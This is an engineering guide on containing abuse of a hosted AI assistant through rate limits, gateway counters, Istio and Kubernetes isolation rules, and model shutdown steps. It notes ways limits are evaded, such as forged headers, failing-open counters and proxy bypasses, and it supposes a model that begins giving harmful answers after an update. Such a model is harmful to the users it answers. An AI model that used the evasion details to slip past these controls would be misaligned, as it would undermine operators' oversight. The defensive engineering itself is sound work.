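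Even an accurate detector can produce many wrongful bans when abuse is rare. A service might have one million accounts, 100 of them abusive, and a detector that catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 abusive accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten automatic bans would be mistakes. Slowing the flagged accounts while someone reviews them would do less damage.

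People need a way to appeal without signing in to the blocked account. The notice should give the general reason for the ban, though it may have to omit details that would help someone evade the detector. A different employee should review the case, with access to the original evidence and the power to reverse the decision. If half of the 1,000 innocent users appealed and each review took 15 minutes, the service would need 125 hours of staff time. It should budget for this before turning on automatic bans, or appeals may wait for weeks.

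A successful appeal may not restore everything at once. Microsoft says SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40 minutes. At OpenAI, whether a removed member's conversations come back depends on the plan and the workspace's retention policy. OpenAI can't currently unblock a safety identifier, so the invented company should first block a suspected user on its own deny list, where it can reverse a mistake by deleting the entry.

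## Slowing a user with rate limits

If the invented company only suspects an account of abuse, it can slow the account instead of blocking it. An innocent user then has to wait between questions but can keep working. A limit also suits a malfunctioning program, such as an agent stuck sending the same request, because its owner may still need its other work. Since some requests still reach the model, investigators can keep monitoring the account's requests and the model's responses.

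OpenAI advises deployers to limit how much each user can do in a day, week or month, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. Deployers have to build this themselves, because OpenAI's own rate limits apply to organisations and projects, not to individual users.

### How a token bucket works

Many rate limiters use a token bucket, a method that the networking textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* applies to data packets. The bucket holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens a second. Each request removes one token, and the limiter refuses requests while the bucket is empty. These tokens are permits to send requests, not model tokens or access tokens.

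Over any period of T seconds, the account can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, which number at most B, and those that arrive during the period, which number at most rT. Each admitted request uses one permit, so

requests admitted ≤ B + rT

Suppose the company sets B to 100 and r to 1 a second. The abusive account sends 5 requests a second, so the bucket loses a net 4 permits a second and a full bucket is empty in 25 seconds. After that, the account gets one request through each second. Over 16 minutes it makes 100 + 960 = 1,060 successful requests, compared with 4,800 without a limit.

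In an emergency, the operator should lower both settings. The table shows the most requests the account could get through in the example.

| Bucket size (B) | Refill rate (r) | First minute | 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 300 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 1 a second | 160 | 1,060 |
| 100 | 1 every 10 seconds | 106 | 196 |
| 1 | 1 a second | 61 | 961 |
| 1 | 1 every 10 seconds | 7 | 97 |

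Lowering only the refill rate still allows a burst of 100 requests, and lowering only the bucket size barely reduces the total number of requests over a longer period. The operator should also test whether lowering the bucket size removes permits the account has saved up.

Even the tightest of these limits is a poor choice when a single answer can do serious harm. Suppose a user tries to get instructions for a weapon past the model's filters, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 62% for 97 attempts. The company should block that user's account, even on fairly weak evidence.

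Some limiters instead use a sliding window, which admits at most a fixed amount L in any 60 seconds. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) points out that a full token bucket of size L, refilling at L a minute, can admit up to 2L in the same time. Microsoft says the older tiers of Azure API Management, its gateway service, use a sliding window and the newer ones use a token bucket, so the same limit may allow a larger burst after a customer moves from an older tier to a newer one.

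Like PayPal's daily caps, Azure's longer-term quotas start afresh at fixed times, such as the start of each hour or day.

### Charging for model tokens

A limiter can also count the model tokens each request uses, so that a long answer uses more of the user's limit than a short one. But nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes it.

Suppose an account has almost reached its limit and sends 20 requests at once. If the limiter counts an answer's tokens only when the answer ends, all 20 requests pass the check. If each answer is 4,000 tokens, the account can exceed its limit by up to 80,000 tokens. The abusive account, with about 100 answers in progress at a time, could exceed it by 400,000.

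The limiter can prevent this by reserving the maximum length of each answer in advance and returning any tokens the model doesn't use. But it then refuses some requests that would have fitted. With 10,000 tokens left, it would admit two of the 20 requests and refuse the other 18, even if each answer would have used only 500 tokens and all 20 would have fitted. Wong (2026), in *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption*, proposes a compromise in which the service uses predicted consumption to choose among requests and the worst case only to check that the chosen request fits.

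Current products handle this differently. The table draws on Microsoft's and OpenAI's documentation, Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, and two AWS guides, *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* and *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*.

| Service | What it counts before the answer | What it counts later |
|---|---|---|
| Azure API Management | An estimate of the prompt, if the operator turns this on or the answer streams | Actual use, once the response arrives |
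| Envoy AI Gateway, in its recommended setup | Nothing, though it checks the remaining budget | Actual use, once the response arrives |
| OpenAI | The larger of the maximum answer length and an estimate based on the request's length | Not stated |
| Anthropic | An estimate of the input | Output tokens as the model produces them |
| Bedrock's runtime endpoint | Input plus the maximum answer length | Adjusts the charge during the answer and returns the unused part |
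| Bedrock's mantle endpoint | Input plus the maximum answer length | Output as the model produces it, stopping the answer if the quota runs out |

Microsoft warns that concurrent requests can exceed the limit in Azure, and gives an example with 20 requests. Unusually, the mantle endpoint can stop an answer partway, so a legitimate user may receive only part of a reply.

Bedrock can reserve too little quota for a request because, for some models on its runtime endpoint, each output token uses 5, 10 or 15 tokens of the quota but is reserved as one. In AWS's example, a request has 4,000 input tokens that count toward the quota and a maximum answer of 1,250 tokens, so Bedrock reserves 5,250. The answer is 1,000 tokens long and each counts five times, so the request uses 9,000. With a maximum of 32,000, Bedrock would reserve 36,000 tokens for the same request. If an application sets no maximum,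 Bedrock reserves the most the model can produce, which AWS describes as the most common cause of unexpected throttling.

The company can also lower the maximum response length in an emergency. If its gateway reduces the suspect account's maximum from 4,000 tokens to 500, then 20 concurrent requests can exceed the limit by at most 10,000 tokens. The lower maximum also cuts off longer answers, which may frustrate an innocent user but makes the account less useful for producing harmful text in bulk.

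### Requests, tokens, concurrency or spending

A limit on requests is the simplest limit to set and takes effect before the model does any work. But many applications send the model several requests to produce one answer, according to *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024), which includes an analysis of Microsoft's Copilot. If the support assistant sends six requests for each question, a limit of one request every ten seconds would make a legitimate question take nearly a minute to answer or fail partway. The paper proposes limiting whole interactions instead of individual requests.

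A limit on requests counts a one-line question the same as a 100-page document. A limit on model tokens accounts for the difference, but it takes effect later if the gateway counts tokens only after an answer is finished. The company could apply both limits and refuse requests from an account that exceeds either.

A concurrency cap limits how many requests an account can have in progress at once. If the cap is c and each answer takes s seconds, the account can finish at most c/s requests a second. If the company allows one request at a time and answers take 20 seconds, the abusive account can finish 48 in 16 minutes. If answers take half a second, the same cap allows two a second, so concurrency caps work best against long answers. They also limit how far an account can exceed a token limit, because fewer unfinished answers are waiting to be counted toward that limit.

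Concurrency matters most for the company's own fallback model, because a graphics processor must hold working data in memory for every token of every request in progress. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured room for 245,088 tokens on one H100 processor running Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model. That works out to about 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each, but only 7 of 32,768. At 5 requests a second, the abusive account could fill the processor's memory with long requests in less than two seconds.

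Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, argues that ordinary rate limits fall short because they ignore memory and concurrency. Cunningham tested a gateway that assigned each customer a priority and refused low-priority requests when a small server was full. The server could handle 16 requests at once, and demand rose to 22. Protected customers waited less than 1.2 seconds for the first word of an answer in 99% of cases. Without the gateway's checks, the equivalent wait rose above 19 seconds. The test compared the gateway only with having no limits, so it doesn't show how much better the gateway is than a simple concurrency cap.

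The company could put the suspect account in the lowest priority class. This would protect other users at busy times but barely slow the account at night, when the server has spare capacity. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) criticises request limits for restricting clients even when the system has room to spare. That objection is fair when the aim is to share capacity, but to limit abuse, the company needs the limit to apply at all times.

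Spending limits are usually too slow and too broad to stop one abusive user. Anthropic pauses an organisation that reaches its monthly cap until the next month or until the organisation obtains a higher limit. The cap ranges from $500 to $200,000 on its standard tiers. A pause would cut off all 200 of the invented company's clients. PayPal's spending rules can apply to one person.

### Separate and shared counters

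A gateway often runs on several servers. If each server counts requests separately, ten servers that each allow 1 request a second together allow 10. The abusive account's 5 requests a second, spread evenly, would amount to half a request a second at each server, so none would be refused.

By default, Envoy's *Local rate limit* applies separately to each running copy of the proxy. According to the documentation for agentgateway, a gateway for AI traffic, three copies with a limit of 100,000 model tokens each allow 300,000 in total. Azure also counts separately at each gateway, including gateways in different regions.

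The company could set each of the ten proxies to a tenth of the intended limit. This works if traffic is evenly spread, but a user whose requests all reach the same proxy would get only a tenth of the allowance. The fraction would also be wrong once the company added or removed proxies. Documentation on pkg.go.dev describes an Envoy option that recalculates the shares as the number of proxies changes.

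A shared counter avoids dividing the limit among the proxies. Envoy's *Global rate limiting* describes a setup in which the proxies check each request with a central service. Envoy's reference version of that service stores the counts in Redis, a fast database. Every request then depends on an extra network call. The document suggests also setting a loose local limit on each proxy, so that a large burst doesn't overwhelm the central service.

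### When the counter fails

Envoy waits 20 milliseconds by default for a reply from the central rate limit service, according to Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*. If the service fails or takes too long, Envoy lets the request through, unless an operator has turned on the "failure_mode_deny" setting, which makes Envoy refuse the request with a 500 error. Solo.io's Gloo Gateway, which uses Envoy, waits 100 milliseconds and also lets requests through by default, according to its *Server Config (Enterprise)* page.

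In the example, failing open would let the abusive account make 5 requests a second again until the counter recovered. Failing closed would block those requests, but also the 995 innocent ones each second. Envoy can instead refuse a chosen percentage of requests, but at 50% the company would still serve 2.5 harmful requests a second while refusing about 500 innocent ones.

A better arrangement is to let the shared limit fail open and keep a tight local limit on the suspect account at every proxy. The local limit doesn't depend on the central service, so it would still work during the outage. Envoy's *Rate limit* lists a counter for requests that Envoy allowed because the check failed. The company should set an alert on this counter, because otherwise staff may think the account is sending few requests when the limit has stopped working.

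Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say in their guides to these limits what happens when a counter fails, so a customer who relies on a limit to contain an abusive user should also monitor the traffic independently.

A gateway may also fail to find the right limit to apply. Envoy AI Gateway can read a different limit for each client from data that an earlier sign-in check attaches to the request. If the data is missing, it applies a general default, so the default should be low. A limit of zero suspends the client, so a faulty lookup that returns zero could cut off an innocent client. A lookup that returns nothing could give a suspended client the default allowance. When usage is counted after each answer finishes, the gateway also admits one more request before a limit of zero takes effect.

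### Choosing whom to count

Every limiter needs a key, the value that determines which requests are counted together. The examples in Azure's documentation use the caller's network address or subscription, but operators can write an expression that selects something else, such as a user ID. The table shows the effect of each choice in the example.

| Key | Who else the limit slows | How the abuser could avoid it |
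|---|---|---|
| Person | Anyone who shares the account, or its owner if someone has stolen it | Open another account |
| Provider's API key | All 200 clients, if they share the key | Use a different key |
| Tenant | Other people at the same client | Get an account at another client |
| Network address | Everyone in the same office or behind the same proxy | Change address |

Counting by person is usually best. The limit affects few bystanders, although it does nothing about an abuser's other accounts.

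If the company counted requests by the provider's key, a limit of 1 request a second would refuse 999 of every 1,000 requests, and the abusive account might still get some of its own through. The provider's own limits can cause a similar problem because they apply to whole organisations. If each harmful answer were 4,000 tokens long, the account would use 1.2 million output tokens a minute. Anthropic allows 800,000 a minute for Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest standard tier, so one person could cause refusals for every client. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for each workspace, so the company could protect the other 199 clients by moving the abuser's client to a separate workspace and limiting it there.

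A rate limit that counts requests by tenant still affects the abuser's colleagues. The abuser's client normally sends about 5 requests a second, and the abuse adds another 5. If the company caps the client at 5 requests a second and refusals fall evenly on both kinds of request, half the legitimate requests fail while 2.5 harmful ones a second still get through. A tenant limit makes more sense when the abuse comes from many accounts at one client.

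Rate limits based on network address are most useful when requests don't identify who sent them. Envoy's *Common rate limit components (proto)* gives the example of limiting all unauthenticated traffic from one address. As with address filtering, the company would have to apply such a limit where users connect, because its gateway receives requests only from the product's own servers.

The key also has to be hard to remove or forge. An Envoy rule that counts by a header doesn't apply to requests without that header. If users can choose the header's value, an abuser can send a new value with each request and get a full bucket every time. The company should take the user's identity from the signed token and refuse requests that don't have a signed token.

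For routine cost control, Envoy AI Gateway recommends counting each combination of user and model separately. In an emergency, this would give the abusive account one allowance on the hosted model and another on the fallback, so the company should count the account's requests to both models together.

Limiters can also check several keys at once. According to Envoy's *Rate limit service (RLS) (proto)*, the central service refuses a request if any of its keys is over the limit. The company could limit the suspect account to one request every 10 seconds and its client to 10 requests a second, about twice the client's normal traffic. The client's other users would notice nothing on an ordinary day, and the client's limit would still cap its total traffic if the abuser moved to new accounts there.

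## Isolating one tenant's traffic with a service mesh

If abuse spreads to many accounts at one client, the hypothetical company may have to cut off the whole client. The proxies in the company's service mesh can do this by refusing or redirecting one program's requests.

Isolating one client's traffic works best if each client has its own copy of the assistant. If one process serves all 200 clients, every request reaches the gateway with the same workload identity, and a rule that blocks that identity blocks every client. The company then has to separate clients by information inside each request, which is harder to trust. The first three rules in this section assume separate copies.

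### Certificates that name a program

Istio usually runs on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of servers called a cluster. Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a pod, sorts pods into namespaces and gives each pod a service account. Suppose the company runs client 42's copy of the assistant in the namespace `client-042`, under a service account named `assistant`.

When the pod starts, an agent beside its proxy creates a private key and sends a certificate signing request to istiod, Istio's control plane, according to Istio's *Security*. Istiod checks the agent's credentials before signing. The agent then passes the certificate and key to the proxy, and repeats the process periodically so that the certificate doesn't expire. The certificate names the pod's service account, in this case `cluster.local/ns/client-042/sa/assistant`, so an ordinary mesh rule can't distinguish between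 two programs that share a service account.

When the assistant calls the company's gateway, the proxies on the two sides exchange certificates and encrypt the connection using mutual TLS. The assistant's proxy checks that the gateway's certificate belongs to an account authorised to run the gateway, so that an impostor can't collect the prompts. The gateway's proxy checks the identity in the assistant's certificate against its rules, then forwards or refuses the request. An abusive user can't change that certificate, even though they can change the text of a request.

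By default, Istio's proxies accept both mutual TLS and unencrypted requests, which come without a certificate. Istio recommends moving to strict mode, in which proxies accept only mutual TLS. The company should switch before relying on a rule that names a client, because a request without a certificate could otherwise bypass the rule.

Istiod needs close protection too. According to Istio's *Security Model*, Istiod can issue any certificate when it acts as the mesh's certificate authority, and it can reprogram any proxy. An intruder who controlled it could impersonate an innocent client or remove a block.

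### From the control plane to each proxy

An operator writes a rule as a short text file and saves it to Kubernetes. Istiod watches for changes, translates the rule into settings for the proxies and sends them out. Each proxy applies new settings as soon as they arrive, but some proxies receive them later than others. For authentication rules, Istio describes delivery as "almost in real time" and does not guarantee that every program receives a change at the same moment. The company should expect a rule that blocks a tenant to spread in the same way.

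Suppose the gateway runs as ten copies, each with its own proxy, and nine of the proxies have received the new rule. If traffic is spread evenly across the copies, a tenth of client 42's requests still get through, including one harmful request every two seconds.

### Refusing one client's requests

The following rule stops client 42's programs from reaching the gateway, and therefore the hosted model or the fallback. The names and port are invented.

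```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: isolate-client-042
  namespace: models              # where the gateway runs
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-gateway         # whose proxies apply the rule
  action: DENY
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        namespaces: ["client-042"]   # taken from the caller's certificate
    to:
    - operation:
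        ports: ["8080"]          # the gateway's port only
```

The rule stops the client's 5 harmful requests a second and its 5 legitimate ones. The other 199 clients notice nothing.

Several rules may apply to the same program. Istio's *Authorization Policy* gives the order in which a proxy works through them:

1. If a CUSTOM rule matches, the proxy asks an outside service, and refuses the request if that service does.
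2. If a DENY rule matches, the proxy refuses the request.
3. If the program has no ALLOW rules, the proxy lets the request through.
4. If an ALLOW rule matches, the proxy lets the request through.
5. Otherwise, the proxy refuses it.

An emergency DENY rule therefore overrides every ALLOW rule, and the operator can add it without editing the existing ones. This also makes a broad DENY rule dangerous. Canonical's *Hardened mode* warns that nobody can add exceptions to a DENY rule that covers the whole cluster. An empty ALLOW rule also refuses all traffic, but operators can then open selected routes with further ALLOW rules. Adding the first ALLOW rule to a program that had none blocks every caller the rule leaves out, under step 5, so a rule written to keep client 17 connected would disconnect the other 199.

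A DENY rule also lets through any request that doesn't quite match it. In an example from Istio, a rule refuses the path `/data/secret` but doesn't refuse `/data//secret`, which the application treats as the same address. Matching on the certificate avoids this problem. The company could also keep an ALLOW rule listing all 200 namespaces and isolate a client by deleting its entry. A mistake would then tend to refuse legitimate requests instead of admitting harmful ones, though someone editing the list in a hurry could easily disconnect the wrong client.

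Istio has an experimental dry-run setting that shows operators how a rule would affect live traffic before they enforce it. As with PayPal's shadow mode, someone has to remember to turn it off.

### A quarantine pool or a fixed reply

If the company prefers not to cut off client 42 completely, it can route the client's traffic to a quarantine pool, a separate copy of the gateway with low limits and detailed logging, perhaps connected only to a smaller model. The client's honest users keep a basic service while investigators watch the traffic. The pool still answers harmful requests, so if a single answer could do serious harm, the company can instead return the same error to every request from the client.

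The next rule does either, in Istio's sidecar mode, where a proxy runs beside each program.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.istio.io/v1
kind: VirtualService
metadata:
  name: model-gateway
  namespace: models
spec:
  hosts: ["model-gateway.models.svc.cluster.local"]
  http:
  - match:
    - sourceNamespace: client-042    # only this client's pods
    fault:                           # delete these five lines
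      abort:                         # to use the quarantine pool
        percentage:
          value: 100                 # every request
        httpStatus: 403              # the fixed reply
    route:
    - destination:
        host: quarantine-gateway.models.svc.cluster.local
  - route:                           # all other clients
    - destination:
        host: model-gateway.models.svc.cluster.local
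```

The fixed reply should be a 403 rather than a 503, because the assistant might treat a 503 as an outage and retry or switch to another model.

Client 42's own proxies apply this routing rule, so an intruder who had taken over one of its pods could bypass it. The company can block traffic that bypasses the rule by keeping the DENY rule on the ordinary gateway as well. The quarantine gateway needs a different label, or the DENY rule will cover it too.

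### Closing the direct route to the provider

Neither rule helps if client 42's pod can connect directly to the provider. The provider's key is stored only in the gateway, but an intruder might use a key stolen elsewhere. A Kubernetes network policy can limit where the pod connects.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-only
  namespace: client-042
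spec:
  podSelector: {}                # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]        # close outbound routes, except:
  egress:
  - to:                          # the model gateway
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: models
    ports:
    - port: 8080
  - to:                          # istiod, for rules and certificates
    - namespaceSelector:
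        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: istio-system
    ports:
    - port: 15012
  - to:                          # name lookups (DNS)
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
```

A real policy would also have to allow traffic to the assistant's database and anything else the assistant needs. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a policy blocking all outbound traffic also blocks name lookups, which most programs need to connect to each other. If the operator forgot to allow traffic to istiod, the pod's proxy could not fetch new rules or renew its certificate.

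These policies can only allow connections. Once any outbound policy covers a pod, Kubernetes blocks every outbound connection that no policy allows. If an older policy in the same namespace allows all outbound traffic, the new one has no effect until the operator finds and removes the old one. A policy also does nothing in a cluster whose network software doesn't support it, even though Kubernetes accepts the file without an error. The company should therefore install and test these policies long before an incident.

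Network policies work with addresses and ports, so they can't allow one website by name. An egress gateway, a proxy through which outbound traffic leaves the cluster, can do this. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* describes using one to limit outbound connections by the source application's identity, a team's namespace or the destination domain. A network policy can then stop all pods except the gateway's from sending traffic out of the cluster.

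Istio warns against relying on a simpler setting, `REGISTRY_ONLY`, which makes sidecar proxies refuse undeclared destinations. A pod can bypass its own sidecar, so the setting is not a security control, though many people treat it as one. The redirection also has to cover the right port. In an example in Istio's *Egress Gateways*, unencrypted traffic on port 80 passes through the egress gateway, while encrypted traffic on port 443 still goes straight to the website. Hosted models generally use encrypted connections, so redirecting only port 80 would leave the direct route to the provider open.

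### When all the clients share one process

If the clients share one process, the DENY rule on `client-042` has nothing to match. The gateway's proxy needs to learn the client's name from the request, preferably from a signed token like the ones PayPal's mint service issues. Istio can verify the signature and read a named field, or claim, inside the token. These lines would replace the end of the first rule:

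```yaml
  action: DENY
  rules:
  - to:
    - operation:
        ports: ["8080"]
    when:
    - key: request.auth.claims[tenant]   # from a verified token
      values: ["client-042"]
  - to:
    - operation:
        ports: ["8080"]
    from:
    - source:
        notRequestPrincipals: ["*"]      # no verified token
```

The second half is necessary because Istio rejects invalid tokens but, by default, accepts requests with no token, so anyone could otherwise avoid the block by leaving the token out. The second half also blocks requests from background jobs that don't carry tokens, so the company should try it in dry-run mode first.

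A plain header is easier to add than a token, but a caller may be able to forge it, which is also a problem with rate limits. If an intruder at client 42 changed `x-tenant: client-042` to `client-017`, the harmful requests would get through and be logged as client 17's, and the company might then cut off client 17 by mistake. A header is trustworthy only if a component that has verified the caller sets it and overwrites any value the caller supplied. Since version 1.30, Istio has offered an option that makes a proxy overwrite the header describing the caller's certificate.

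A correct header rule can still fail because of a bug in the proxy. NVD's *CVE-2026-26308 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Envoy, the proxy inside Istio, joined the values of repeated headers into one string. A request with two tenant headers might therefore produce `client-042,client-017`, and a DENY rule looking for exactly `client-042` would let the request pass.

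Token verification was also flawed. When istiod failed to fetch the keys for checking tokens, it used default keys that anyone could look up, so an attacker could forge a token. Istio (2026) disclosed both problems in the same bulletin. They affected version 1.29.0 and many releases in the 1.27 and 1.28 series. A later bulletin (Istio, 2026) reports a third flaw, in rules that name service accounts. Istio treated a dot in the name as a pattern character, so a rule for `team.a` could also match `team-a`. Version 1.29.1 still had this flaw, so a company that had updated only to that version needed to update again.

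### Sidecars or ambient mode

In Istio's newer ambient mode, each server runs one layer 4 proxy, called ztunnel, instead of a proxy in every pod. The ztunnel encrypts connections and checks the identities of programs. Istio's *Overview* explains that operators who want rules about the contents of requests add waypoint proxies, which run outside the applications' pods. The table compares the two modes using Istio's own figures, with delays at the 90th and 99th percentiles.

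| | Sidecar mode | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a program to the mesh | Its pods have to restart | No restart |
| Rules about tokens or headers | At any proxy | Only at a waypoint |
| Added delay | 0.63–0.88 ms | 0.16–0.20 ms; 0.40–0.50 ms for a waypoint |
| Average resource cost | Large | Small |
| Location of private keys | Each program has its own | Each ztunnel holds those for its server |
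| Can an intruder in a pod reach mesh keys? | Yes | No |

Neither delay matters much for a support assistant. If each client has its own namespace, ambient mode without waypoints can isolate one client with little overhead. If the clients share a process, the company needs sidecars or waypoints to read the clients' tokens.

A rule that works in one setup may block too much traffic when a ztunnel enforces it, because a ztunnel can't read tokens or headers. Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy* says that a rule depending on either will "fail safe by becoming a DENY policy". *A Guide to Authorization Policy in Ambient Mesh* explains that the ztunnel drops the unreadable conditions from a DENY rule and enforces the rest, so a rule against POST requests from client 42 blocks all of that client's requests. The token rule above would keep only its port condition and refuse all 200 clients.

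Adding a waypoint can cause the opposite failure. The gateway's ztunnel then receives connections from the waypoint and reads the waypoint's certificate, so the first DENY rule no longer matches client 42. The waypoint also ignores that rule, because it selects programs by label. The operator has to attach the rule to the gateway's service through the `targetRefs` field.

A waypoint checks permissions before it routes a request, and it applies the rules of the service the caller originally addressed, according to Ambient Mesh's *Authorization policy with waypoint proxies*. A DENY rule on the ordinary gateway would therefore block client 42's requests before they could reach the quarantine pool.

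### Why some requests still get through

If some proxies still have the old rule, some of client 42's requests succeed and others fail, and the successful ones all pass through the same few copies of the gateway. Fewer requests get through within moments if those proxies are just slow to update, but waiting won't help if they have rejected the new settings. Istio recommends checking rules with `istioctl analyze` and watching `pilot_total_xds_rejects`, a count of rejected settings. Kubernetes provides no equivalent for network policies, so an operator can't determine from its records exactly when one took effect.

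Connections that were open before the block are a harder problem to spot. Programs and proxies reuse connections, so one that predates a network policy may carry new requests for hours. In Kubernetes, the network plugin determines whether a new policy closes existing connections, and according to Istio, operators may have to restart its proxies. An operator who tests the block from a new pod will be refused, because the pod has to open a new connection, but the gateway's log will still show client 42's traffic. Restarting client 42's pods closes their connections and disturbs only that client, whereas restarting the gateway's proxies could interrupt all 200 clients.

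Mesh authorisation rules have a smaller gap, because the proxy checks each request only on arrival and answers in progress can still finish.

Traffic can also bypass a proxy. Sidecars handle only TCP connections, and operators can exempt particular ports. A program may be able to remove the settings that direct its traffic through its own sidecar. It can't do this to another pod's sidecar, which is why the DENY rule belongs at the gateway. Most network plugins also don't apply network policies to pods that use their server's network address directly. Operators can detect a bypass by looking for requests in the provider's usage records that are missing from the gateway's log. If the intruder uses a stolen key, they can look for unexplained connections to the provider in the cluster's network records.

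Isolation sometimes fails because of bugs in the mesh software. Version 1.31 of Istio fixed a bug that let traffic from some entry gateways skip the waypoints that enforce rules for services in other clusters. It fixed another that could match a pod with a different pod's network settings and send its traffic under the wrong identity. The second bug could have caused a block on client 42 to miss that client or affect another one.

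A network policy can't read encrypted requests. A sidecar can read traffic that the mesh encrypted, because it holds the keys, but not a request that the assistant encrypted for the provider before passing it to the sidecar. In sidecar mode, a DENY rule treats any condition the proxy can't read as matched, so it can refuse requests from other clients too. If refusals suddenly rise at every client, the operator should withdraw the rule and block client 42 by its certificate or at the gateway.

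Finally, clients may share parts of the system that no rule separates. If client 42 queued 20,000 prompts before the block, a shared worker program may send them to the model under the worker's own certificate, and the gateway would log them as coming from the worker. A shared cache can give client 42 stored answers after the block, and it can give other clients harmful answers that client 42's users produced. Each job and stored answer should carry the client's identity, and the quarantine pool needs its own queue and cache.

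### Namespaces, clusters and cloud accounts

The company could separate its clients more thoroughly before an incident. The table gives a rough comparison for the example.

| Boundary | What clients still share | Strength | Cost for 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Servers, istiod and the gateway | Good against ordinary traffic; weak if an intruder controls a server or istiod | Mostly the work of writing rules |
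| Cluster | The cloud account and its administrators | Protects against a takeover of another client's cluster | Separate servers and upgrades for each client |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider, and any links the company sets up | Strongest; separate credentials, and the company can suspend one account | The cost of a cluster, plus separate billing, keys and permissions |

The shared cluster might need 20 servers, while 200 separate clusters would need 600 if each needed three to survive a breakdown. The company could give most clients namespaces and reserve separate clusters for the few whose work is most sensitive. A cheaper step is to give those few their own gateway. Istio suggests something similar for sensitive services, such as a dedicated entry gateway for a payments site.

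None of these boundaries limits the damage from revoking a provider key that all the clients still share.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

A cloud provider can also cut off part of a customer's organisation. In September 2025, Microsoft did this to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense.

On August 6, the Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On August 15, Microsoft opened a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited such use (Microsoft, 2025).

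Microsoft announced the result on September 25, according to *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. A subscription is the unit in which an Azure customer holds and pays for services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith did not describe how engineers disabled the services or how long the change took to take effect.

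Microsoft said it never opened the ministry's stored content. It relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A provider that keeps such commitments may therefore depend on outsiders to discover misuse. Fifty days passed between the article and the announcement, so the speed of the technical cutoff probably made little difference to the total response time.

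Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

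## Switching off a model endpoint

Suppose that after an update, the hosted model starts giving five harmful answers a second to ordinary questions, spread across all 200 clients. The example company has to switch the model off for everyone and either send the traffic to its fallback model or reject the requests.

Many companies had to remove a model at short notice in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). APIYI, which resells access to models, announced its own pause about five hours after the order (*claude-fable-5 supply paused*, 2026).

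### A hosted model

The company can cut off a hosted model in three places, normally in this order:

1. Disable the model in the gateway's model list, and remove it from any list of fallback models.
2. Remove the company's permission to call the model, if the provider or cloud host controls access to each model separately.
3. Block the network route from the gateway to the provider.

The first step is the easiest to reverse. The second also stops programs that bypass the gateway. The third is the broadest because a provider often serves many models from one address, and the company would lose access to all of them.

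A change to a model list can take time to reach everyone. GitLab, which sells software-development tools with built-in AI, lets customers restrict its chat assistant to chosen models. According to GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models*, the restriction also covers outside tools that use GitLab's credentials, and requests for an unlisted model get a 403 error. But the change applies only to new tokens, and existing ones can stay valid for up to an hour, long enough for 18,000 harmful answers in the example. Customers also have to choose another default model before they can remove the current one from the list.

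### A model on the company's own servers

If the company's own fallback model is at fault, the company can do more, because it runs the servers:

1. Remove the model from the gateway's routing.
2. Turn off anything that would restart the model automatically.
3. Stop the serving processes, the programs that load the model's weights and generate text.

Several systems can automatically restart an endpoint after it is switched off, and operators can easily miss one. Kubernetes replaces a pod that stops, so the operator has to set the number of copies to zero instead of deleting pods. An autoscaler, which adds copies when demand rises, may start new ones. A deployment system may also reset the number of copies to the value in its configuration file.

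The "Make It Stop!" section of GitLab's *Disaster Recovery* says engineers can keep GitLab's deployment system from changing production by switching deployments to manual or declaring a deploy freeze. A freeze may also delay a fix that needs a deployment. The company running the model can also remove the servers' permission to read the weights, so that a new copy can't load them. It shouldn't delete the weights, because investigators may need them.

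The table shows what each step usually stops.

| Step | New requests | Answers in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a hosted model in the gateway | Stops those that pass through the gateway | Usually continue |
| Remove permission to call it | Stops those that use the company's credentials | Usually continue |
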